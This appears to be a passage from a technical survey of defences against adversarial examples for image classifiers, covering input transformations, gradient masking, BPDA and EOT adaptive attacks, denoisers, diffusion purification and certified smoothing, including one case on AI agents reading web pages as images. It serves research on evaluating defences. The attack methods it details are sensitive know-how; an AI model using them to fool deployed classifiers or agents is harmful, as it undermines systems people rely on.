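Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits, which gives eight levels about 36 apart. The values 100 and 108 both become 109, so a perturbation of 8 disappears. But 88 becomes 73 and 96 becomes 109, so the same perturbation grows to 36. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8 crosses a rounding threshold about 22% of the time, so the average change after rounding is still about 8. Rounding works much better on pictures that are nearly all black and white, where few values lie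 near a threshold.

JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves. It then rounds the strength of each wave instead of the pixel values, usually in larger steps for the finer waves, so faint, fine-grained noise often rounds to zero.

Total-variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. It looks for the image z that minimises

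‖k ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where k is a mask with ones on the kept pixels, and TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term keeps z close to the surviving pixels, and the second favours smoothness. A row of pixels with the values 100, 108, 100, 108 has a total variation of 24, and a flat row of 104s has none, so the solver prefers to flatten the ripple. A single step from 100 to 200 costs the same as a gradual climb between them, which is why strong edges tend to survive.

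Image quilting goes furthest of these transformations, replacing each small patch of the image with a similar one from a library of clean patches and cutting the overlaps so that the seams don't show. Guo and colleagues used 5-by-5-pixel patches and a library of a million, taken from the ImageNet training set. In some experiments they picked at random among the ten closest matches. Every pixel in the result comes from the library, but the attacked image still determines which patches the search finds.

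### The accuracies first reported

Guo and colleagues measured a perturbation by dividing its l2 size by that of the image. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 128, changing every value by 8 gives 0.0625. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version, DeepFool, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The last two look for a small l2 change. Without a defence, FGSM fooled a ResNet-50 on 80% to 90% of images, and the other three attacks fooled it on nearly every image.

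The transformations worked better when the network had also been trained on transformed images. The table shows accuracy for three such networks when the attacker had access to the retrained network and used perturbations of size 0.06.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
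| DeepFool | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak even in this test. When the attacker had only an ordinary ResNet-50, the best combination of defences classified about 71% of images correctly under all four attacks.

Guo and colleagues call the setting in the table grey-box, though their use of the term is unusual. The attacker has the network's parameters but doesn't know that a transformation comes first. None of the attacks was designed to get past the transformation. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the two methods that look strongest also have drawbacks. Total-variation minimisation slows the classifier down because it solves a new optimisation problem for every image, and quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

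### Feature squeezing, a transformation used as an alarm

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses transformations to detect attacks. Its detector runs the model on the original image and on a "squeezed" copy, then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities to get a score from 0 to 2. If the model gives boat 0.9 and car 0.1 on the original, but boat 0.2 and car 0.8 on the copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

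For ImageNet, the best detector made three copies of each image. One had 5 bits per colour, one had a median blur (each pixel takes the median value of a small window), and one averaged similar patches from a wider area. The detector rejected an image if the largest of the three scores exceeded 1.21, as it would for the image in the example. This threshold was chosen so that at most 5% of the legitimate images used to set it would be rejected.

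Xu and colleagues reported detection rates of 98% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. These rates are averages that depend on the mix of attacks. Six of the nine attacks used on ImageNet were variants of the Carlini–Wagner method, and the detector caught at least 91% of the examples from each. It caught 64% of the examples from an iterative sign attack much like PGD and 43% of those from FGSM, even though the iterative attack changed no pixel value by more than about 1 and FGSM changed none by more than about 2.

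Here too the attackers knew the model but not the defence. Xu and colleagues warned against using a single squeezer as the whole defence. If the squeezer rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker can send a picture that looks uniformly grey, with each pixel just above or below the halfway mark, and so choose exactly what the model receives. Their detector would flag this picture, because the model's output for the grey original differs from its output for the rounded version.

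Attackers who knew about the detector soon beat it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks with low distortion that defeat both the individual squeezers and the combined detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) shows that running existing attacks at stronger settings was enough. Xu and colleagues had argued that larger perturbations could make images unrecognisable, but the 2018 attacks caused little visible distortion.

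### How a defence hides the gradient

PGD needs the gradient of the whole system h(g(x)), which is the classifier's gradient multiplied by the slope of the transformation g. When g rounds its input, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, where it is undefined, so PGD has no direction to follow. Quilting has the same problem because choosing a patch from a library is not a smooth operation. When g is random, the gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.

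In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the usual method of finding them fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes masking inevitable. Gradients can also shrink to nothing or become extremely large when a defence passes the image through a network many times in a row, as some learned denoisers do.

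Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and impossible to differentiate. They considered it a weakness of adversarially trained networks that an attacker can differentiate them.

### Recovering the direction

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a step-like transformation, whose true slope is zero or undefined. The attacker runs the real transformation g when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation is the identity, which treats g(x) as x and so has a slope of 1.

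Take a single pixel with the value 72, a defence that rounds to the nearest ten, and a classifier with the score v − 62, where v is the rounded value and a positive score means the correct label. The perturbation budget is 8 and each step is 2. The true slope of the system is zero at every value below, so ordinary PGD never moves. With BPDA the attacker uses a slope of 1 and keeps lowering the pixel:

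| Step | Pixel value | Rounded value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 70 | 8 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 8 |
| 2 | 68 | 70 | 8 |
| 3 | 66 | 70 | 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 60 | −2 |

The output doesn't change for three steps, and then the label flips. The attacker must keep the real rounding when computing the output. Without it, the attacker would calculate a final score of 64 − 62 = 2 and discard a perturbation that works.

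The identity function is a good approximation because a useful transformation has to leave the image looking much the same. A transformation that changed the image enough to make the approximation poor would probably also reduce accuracy on clean images.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the gradient of the loss for one pixel is +3 for half of the defender's random crops and −1 for the other half. PGD uses only the sign, so an attacker who samples one crop at a time raises the pixel's value as often as they lower it and makes no progress on average. The average gradient is +1, so an attacker who averages first raises the value at every step, which increases the expected loss. Against one randomised network, ten draws per step gave the attackers a useful gradient.

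### What remained under adaptive attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* first reproduced Guo and colleagues' result on a different ImageNet network, where the strongest transformations kept over 60% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01. The attackers then used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and a combination of EOT and BPDA against total-variation minimisation and quilting. Accuracy for the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attackers could make the network return any label they chose. They knew the distribution of the defence's random choices but not the choices themselves.

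The smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered was 0.01. In an image with a root-mean-square value of 128, a perturbation of that size typically changes each pixel value by about 1.3. (The study's text also gives the budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its summary of results gives 0.005, which matches the 1.3.) The study notes in a footnote that the defence might do better if the attacker lacked full details of the quilting process.

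Guo and colleagues' defence was one of nine accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, but an attack using EOT achieved this and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. PGD adversarial training was also among the nine, and the attackers couldn't reduce its robustness below the claimed level.

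The study lists five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. A transfer attack doesn't use the defended model's gradients, so its greater success suggests that the encoding was hiding them. BPDA, an attack that approximates hidden gradients, reduced accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training without the encoding.

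### Thirteen more defences, and the rules that followed

Researchers took the lesson to heart, at least on paper. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. Three of the results, all on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8, were:

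| Defence | Method | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combines networks trained on different two-way splits of the classes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% accuracy |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise and checks whether the class scores shift | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

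The last one is closely related to feature squeezing. Its designers had already tested it with PGD and EOT, but PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence in the wrong label, and the detector picks this up. Averaging over the noise with EOT helped only once Tramèr and colleagues also changed the attack's objective. They perturbed the attacked image until its class scores matched those of a clean image from another class, so the detector found nothing unusual.

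Another of the thirteen was an input transformation that keeps only the strongest wave patterns in an image, much as JPEG does. Its designers had tested it on adversarial examples made for an undefended network. Every step of the transformation is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues included the transformation in their attack. They needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed without the defence.

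Their advice to anyone testing a defence draws on such cases. The attack should cover the whole system, including any preprocessing, and should start as simply as possible. If the defence has many parts, the tester should find out which ones matter and target those. The tester should choose a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack, and try several ways of raising it, including black-box queries. PGD also needs enough steps, and k-Winners Take All had been tested with only 20 to 40.

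Defences that add another component to adversarial training can look impressive under weak attacks. Xu and colleagues reported 94.21% accuracy on MNIST for an adversarially trained network behind a black-and-white filter, compared with 14.84% for the network alone at the same noise level, but the attackers in that test ignored the filter. Tramèr and colleagues found many combined defences that were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained against an attack that the added component had weakened.

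No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Software can still help with screening. Talluri reports that an automatic check for masked gradients was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, although that figure doesn't measure how many gradient-masking defences the check missed.

### Attackers who cannot adapt

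A defence that fails against white-box attacks could still be useful against an attacker who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of nine defences, treats this as an open question. The strongest evidence for simple transformations is the 71% accuracy that Guo and colleagues reported against transferred perturbations, since the most accurate network in that test scored only about 75% on clean images. However, some of that accuracy may be due to poor transfer. Three of the four networks had a different architecture from the surrogate, and the comparison includes no undefended copies of them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such a test can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

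Transfer attacks have also improved. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes HGD, a denoiser trained to remove adversarial noise, though it doesn't cover JPEG or bit-depth reduction. With the same surrogate and a budget of 16, the old iterative FGSM fooled the model behind HGD on 5.9% of images, while the newer GRA attack fooled it on 73.6%. A fixed filter not trained on adversarial noise is unlikely to hold up much better. One family of transfer attacks computes gradients on transformed copies of the image, which may help the perturbation survive a defender's resizing or blurring even if the attacker doesn't know about that defence.

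A simple filter gives some protection against old or careless attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by an amount that depends on its strength. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, where the attackers ignored the filter, reducing colour depth to 5 bits raised average accuracy under attack from 2.8% to 30.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. A small median blur raised accuracy under attack to 68.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Such filters have their best chance against a zero-query attack on a scene, because the attacker can't find out which one is in use. But JPEG and blurring are easy to guess, and the attacker can put both in front of the surrogate before computing the perturbation.

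## Learned denoisers, from guided denoising to diffusion models

A denoiser is a neural network that learns from examples how to turn a damaged image back into a clean one, whereas JPEG compression and blurring apply a fixed rule to every image. Researchers use the term purification for cleaning each input with a denoiser, or another generative model, before classification. The classifier doesn't change, so one denoiser can in principle protect many classifiers.

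### Training on features instead of pixels

A denoiser can be trained by giving it attacked images and penalising the pixel difference between its output and the clean originals. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tried this first on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 16, their better network cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, but the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%.

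They found that the classifier's layers amplify whatever noise the denoiser leaves behind. The direction of this noise can matter more than its size. Suppose a linear score adds up 1,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If one denoiser leaves an error of 1 in every value, always with the sign that lowers the score, the score drops by 10. If another leaves errors of 3 with random signs, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by about 1. Training on pixel error favours the first denoiser, although the second protects the classifier better.

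The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) therefore has a different loss:

L = ‖ f(x̂) − f(x) ‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised image, and f is the output of a layer near the top of the classifier. One version uses the last convolutional layer, and another uses the logits, which are the raw class scores. The classifier's parameters stay fixed, and training needs no true labels. Liao and colleagues trained on 30,000 photographs and 210,000 attacked copies, which they computed in advance with one-step and iterative sign attacks on three networks.

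The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, the classifier they defended. Ensemble adversarial training, the leading method for large images at the time, trains a classifier on perturbations computed on several networks.

| Defence | Clean | Attack on known classifiers, ε = 4 | Same, ε = 16 | Transfer attack, ε = 4 | Same, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
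| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

The denoiser also worked on a different classifier, a ResNet, and on 250 classes that Liao and colleagues had left out of its training. A version of it won the defence competition at the NIPS 2017 conference, ahead of 106 other teams.

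The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. HGD removes some of the adversarial noise but also adds a perturbation that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. Liao and colleagues suggest calling it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

The attackers in these tests knew the classifier but not the denoiser, according to a footnote in the study. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier as one network. With a budget of only 4, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. HGD is differentiable and has no randomness, so they did not need techniques for recovering hidden gradients.

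An attacker can treat a differentiable denoiser and the classifier behind it as one deeper classifier. Liao and colleagues computed their training attacks once, against undefended networks, so the denoiser was never trained on perturbations aimed at the combination. Adversarial training avoids this problem by computing new attacks on the current model at every update.

### A purifier that learns without labels

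Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, brought part of that procedure to denoising. Their Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) trains on freshly computed attacks, although these target a fixed feature extractor and not the purifier itself. The extractor is a VGG network, already trained on ImageNet. Each round of training works as follows:

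1. Add random noise to a clean image x. An exact copy would have the same features as x, which would leave the attack without a useful starting direction.
2. Take repeated sign-gradient steps that push the copy's VGG features as far as possible from those of x, within an l∞ budget. The result is x′.
3. Pass x′ through the purifier P.
4. Update P to lower a weighted sum of three losses.
5. Update a critic, a second network that learns to tell purified images from clean ones.

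The three losses combine as

0.005 · L_adv + 0.01 · L_img + 1 · L_feat

The feature loss, L_feat, is the mean absolute difference between the VGG features of P(x′) and x. The pixel loss, L_img, is the l2 distance between the two images and encourages smoothness. The adversarial loss, L_adv, falls when the critic classifies purified images as clean, and it helps restore fine texture. Without the feature loss, the purifier learned nothing useful.

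No step needs a class label, so the same purifier can protect both classifiers and object detectors. Naseer and colleagues trained it on 25,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects. But they resized each photograph to 480 by 480 pixels and trained on random crops of 128 by 128, each about 7% of the scene. With such small crops and no labels, the purifier had little opportunity to learn which objects belong together.

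In the main test, NRP protected an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier against transfer attacks with a budget of 16. The strongest attack, computed on several surrogates at once, succeeded 31.9% of the time against NRP, 82.6% against HGD and 83.4% against JPEG compression. Another test attacked Mask R-CNN, an object detector, with perturbations from a generator trained to fool a classifier. The detector's score fell from 59.9 on clean images to 8.1 under attack. NRP raised it to 50.3, while the best of the JPEG and smoothing filters raised it only to 15.1. NRP lowered the score on clean images by 5.5 points.

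In an adaptive test, the attacker trained a substitute purifier on the same data with the same method, crafted adversarial examples through it, and transferred them to the defended model. The success rate against Inception-v3 was at most 29.7%, compared with 77.4% for the attack on the undefended model. This grey-box test did not include the end-to-end white-box attack that defeated HGD.

### Adding noise and taking it away

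HGD and NRP both learn from adversarial examples, so they may depend on the attacks in their training. A diffusion model learns only from clean images and ordinary random noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build DiffPure, which needs no training on attacks and no change to the classifier. It handles each image in four steps:

1. Choose a time t\* on a scale from 0, the image itself, to 1, pure noise.
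2. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise: x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · η.
3. Run the model's reverse process from t\* back to 0. At each small step, the network estimates how to move towards a plausible clean image, and the process also adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

In the second step, xₐ is the attacked image and η is standard Gaussian noise. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* grows. With the usual schedule, t\* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 41, while a perturbation of 8 shrinks to 7.6.

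The noise easily hides the change to any single pixel, but the pixels of an adversarial example change in a coordinated way. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8, the perturbation has an l2 norm of about 420 after shrinking, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise along the same direction. Someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could therefore still tell whether the noisy image had been attacked. The reverse process has to remove this partly hidden pattern without access to the clean image or the perturbation.

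More noise covers the pattern better. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as t\* increases. But more noise also destroys more of what identifies the object, and the reverse process may then produce a clean picture of something else. Nie and colleagues also proved that the distance between the purified image and the original is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t\*. This bound limits the harm that purification can do, but it does not prove that purification removes the attack.

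In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t\* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t\* was 0.075 for an l∞ attack, 0.1 for an l2 attack and 0.15 for StAdv, which bends the image by shifting pixels.

Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 random test images per dataset, using AutoAttack with EOT. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8, DiffPure had 89.02% clean and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 and a ResNet-50, DiffPure reached 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training. Its advantage was larger against attacks that adversarial training hadn't covered. Under StAdv, a CIFAR-10 model trained against l∞ attacks had 4.8% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for DiffPure.

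Nie and colleagues also tested a version of DiffPure with a deterministic reverse process. It had slightly higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%, 31 points lower than with the random process. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the model, but it could equally mean that randomness made the attack fail.

### Better gradients, lower accuracy

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through the whole reverse process, which can take dozens or hundreds of network calls. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every call, so it runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which calculates the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the reverse process. This needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

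Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shorter route. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Their attacker backpropagates directly through this short version, then tests the perturbed image on the full defence. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged over 20 random draws at each one. These are their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8:

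| Attack | How the attacker gets the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Approximates the purifier | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Direct, through the short version | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Direct, through the short version | 46.84% |

Adversarial training on the same architecture kept about 66% accuracy under PGD, so DiffPure went from 5 points ahead to 19 points behind. The gap was smaller on ImageNet, where DiffPure reached 38.71% and the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 39.11%. But Lee and Kim ran only 20 PGD steps against purifiers on ImageNet, so DiffPure's figure there may be too high.

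The first row is so high because BPDA often treats a purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several purifiers respond to small changes in their input. JPEG and simple blurring stay close to the identity, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, so their real gradients differ from those BPDA assumes. The comparison also suggests that purifiers seldom restore the original image and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation.

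Weak tests had also led to poor designs. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, pulls each denoised image back towards the input to keep more of the original content. One form of this guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% and made almost no difference to robust accuracy under BPDA. Under PGD with direct gradients, it reduced robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%, presumably because it restored the perturbation along with the content. Lee and Kim also found that purification can weaken an adversarially trained classifier. Adding a purifier with t\* = 0.1 reduced one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped.

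Lee and Kim then proposed a purifier that cleans each image eight times, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last. It still fell short of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at 55.82%, but slightly exceeded it on ImageNet, at 42.15%.

### One attempt or many

Even with better gradients, EOT still averages over many random purifications, including those that no small perturbation could exploit. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this average can give the attacker a poor direction, so they concentrate the attack on the vulnerable purifications. They also criticise testing each adversarial example only once.

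A randomised defence may stop an attacked image on one attempt and fail on the next. If each random purification has a 20% chance of leaving the classifier fooled, a single test gives a robust accuracy of 80%. But an attacker who submits the same image ten times succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single test is therefore a fair measure against a zero-query attack, but it overstates the robustness of a service that accepts unlimited uploads.

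Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, question the assumption behind diffusion purification that the reverse process pulls any input towards natural images. They prove that a gradient attack on the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model, whose outputs then follow an adversarial distribution. The attacker can therefore steer the purifier into producing images that fool the classifier. They attribute earlier high scores to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each input only once. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence collapses when tests account for randomness and resubmission. According to Talluri, the attack also defeats a version that purifies several copies and takes a majority vote.

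Kassis and colleagues added an attack that makes smooth changes across the image, which are harder for denoisers to remove than fine-grained noise. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, tests this attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 random draws. A version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0% robust accuracy. The attack is guided by a measure of perceptual similarity and has no ordinary l∞ limit, so this result doesn't replace Lee and Kim's 46.84% for a budget of 8. It does show that a denoiser can remove faint noise but fail to remove an attack.

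### Purifiers and tests in 2026

*TARO* reports that its purifier, which adjusts the image by optimisation, remains substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack. The purifier also withstands perturbations transferred from attacks on DiffPure, but this is a weaker test because the attacker does not adapt to the new method. Independent attackers would need to test *TARO* before its advantage over DiffPure is established.

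Newer purifiers at least face stricter tests. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's protocol of PGD with 20 random draws. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training, though it acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. Lee and Kim's tests suggest that the choice of attack can matter a great deal, since DiffPure scored 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

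Memory is also less of an obstacle to exact-gradient attacks than it was, so there is now little reason for an evaluation to rely on BPDA alone. With gradient checkpointing, which *ADBM* (2024) used to attack diffusion purifiers, the attacker stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) extends exact-gradient tests to purifiers based on other generative models.

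The same issues arise for AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on pages from a web shop. The robustness came from the overall amount of noise, and estimating where to add noise, or how much, gave no further benefit. When the defence was JPEG compression, an attacker who knew about it and adapted to the page reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3%.

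Denoisers look better when the attacker has to rely on transfer. The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses a budget of 16, covers HGD, NRP and DiffPure. The table shows how often an old attack and a newer one led to a wrong label.

| Defence | Iterative FGSM | GRA | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% | 10.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 43.1% | 16.9 |
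| DiffPure | 8.7% | 41.3% | 32.6 |
| NRP | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| HGD | 5.9% | 73.6% | 67.7 |

The percentages include images that the defended model would get wrong without an attack, so the increase is a better measure of the effect of a stronger attack. DiffPure had the lowest error rate under GRA, but its lead over adversarial training shrank from 31 percentage points to 8. NRP did far worse than its designers, Naseer and colleagues, had reported. They measured a 5.8% success rate for MI-FGSM, an attack that uses momentum, when it was computed on a ResNet-152. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 58.5% when the same attack was computed on a ResNet-50. Naseer and colleagues had put NRP in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which may explain part of the difference.

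### Denoising with a certificate

None of the defences so far comes with a certificate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains one with a smoothed classifier. This runs the original classifier on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the highest probability of any other label. The prediction cannot change under any perturbation with an l2 size below

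R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because a perturbation only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Most of the shifted cloud still overlaps the original one if the shift is small compared with σ, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attacker moves straight towards it. A perturbation of size d can then reduce the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raise the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ), but can do no more than that:

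| l2 size of perturbation | Winner's lowest possible share | Runner-up's highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.64 | 50% | 50% |

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it from random samples and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, such as 99.9%. Certification also takes a lot of computation, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Even if the network gave all the copies the same label, the lower limit on pA would keep R below about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

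An ordinary classifier performs poorly on very noisy images, which lowers pA and shrinks the radius. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a learned denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The classifier then votes on denoised copies, and the proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form one function. One of the training losses trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the same answer for the denoised and clean images, much as HGD does. Unlike HGD, the denoiser only has to handle random noise, which an attacker cannot choose.

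Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They chose the time t\* at which the model's noise level corresponds to σ, then removed the noise in a single step. For σ = 0.5, the usual schedule gives a t\* of about 0.26, well above the 0.1 that DiffPure used on CIFAR-10.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. On ImageNet, at an l2 radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% and Carlini and colleagues reached 71%. Carlini and colleagues' defence uses the same kind of model as DiffPure and similar steps, but unlike DiffPure it comes with a proof. The proof depends on the vote over noisy copies and on noise that the attacker can't control, not on how well the denoiser removes adversarial patterns.

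### How far the certificate reaches

The proof depends only on the size of the perturbation. If its l2 size is below R, the prediction stays the same, whether the attacker runs PGD through the denoiser, trains a generator on street scenes, or chooses false labels that are consistent with one another. Knowledge of the scene therefore gives the attacker no advantage within that radius. A better attack cannot lower the certified accuracy either, because the certificate already covers every perturbation within it.

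However, the radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the budgets used against scenes. A colour photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has 562,500 values. If an attacker changes each by 10 out of 255, the l2 size of the change is 750 × 10/255, or about 29. This is roughly 46 times the radius.

The gap depends on the number of values, since the l2 size of a uniform change grows with its square root:

| Image | Colour values | l2 size if every value moves by 10 | Multiple of 0.64 | Largest uniform change within 0.64 |
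|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 out of 255 |
| Typical classifier input, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 15.2 | 24 | 0.42 out of 255 |
| Scene photograph, 500 by 375 | 562,500 | 29.4 | 46 | 0.22 out of 255 |

On the scene photograph, a change of one level out of 255, the smallest an ordinary image file can store, is too large to certify if the attacker makes it to every pixel. More noise would widen the certified radius, but to certify a radius of 29.4 with the same vote shares, σ would have to be about 23 times the full range from black to white, and no object would remain recognisable.

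The certificate gives no information about attacks outside its radius. A budget of 16 on a typical classifier input allows an l2 change of about 24, which is outside the radius, so the resistance of randomised smoothing in the transfer benchmark is experimental rather than certified. Visible patches are also outside the radius, because changing a single colour value from 0 to 255 is already an l2 change of 1, and a patch changes thousands of values.

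## Hardened architectures

The denoisers described so far alter the image but not the classifier. A designer can instead change the classifier, for example by adding layers that smooth its internal signals or by combining the outputs of several layers. Researchers often introduce a new design together with longer training or a larger network, so headline scores seldom show how much the design itself helps. The most informative experiments train two designs the same way and run the same attack on both.

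### Denoising inside the network

A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers with one channel for each kind of pattern. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of clean and attacked images. The strong values lay mostly on the object in clean images, but in attacked images they also appeared in areas with no relevant content, even though the pixels had changed only slightly.

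Their best remedy was a block that replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions, a filter known as non-local means:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ, with f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d )

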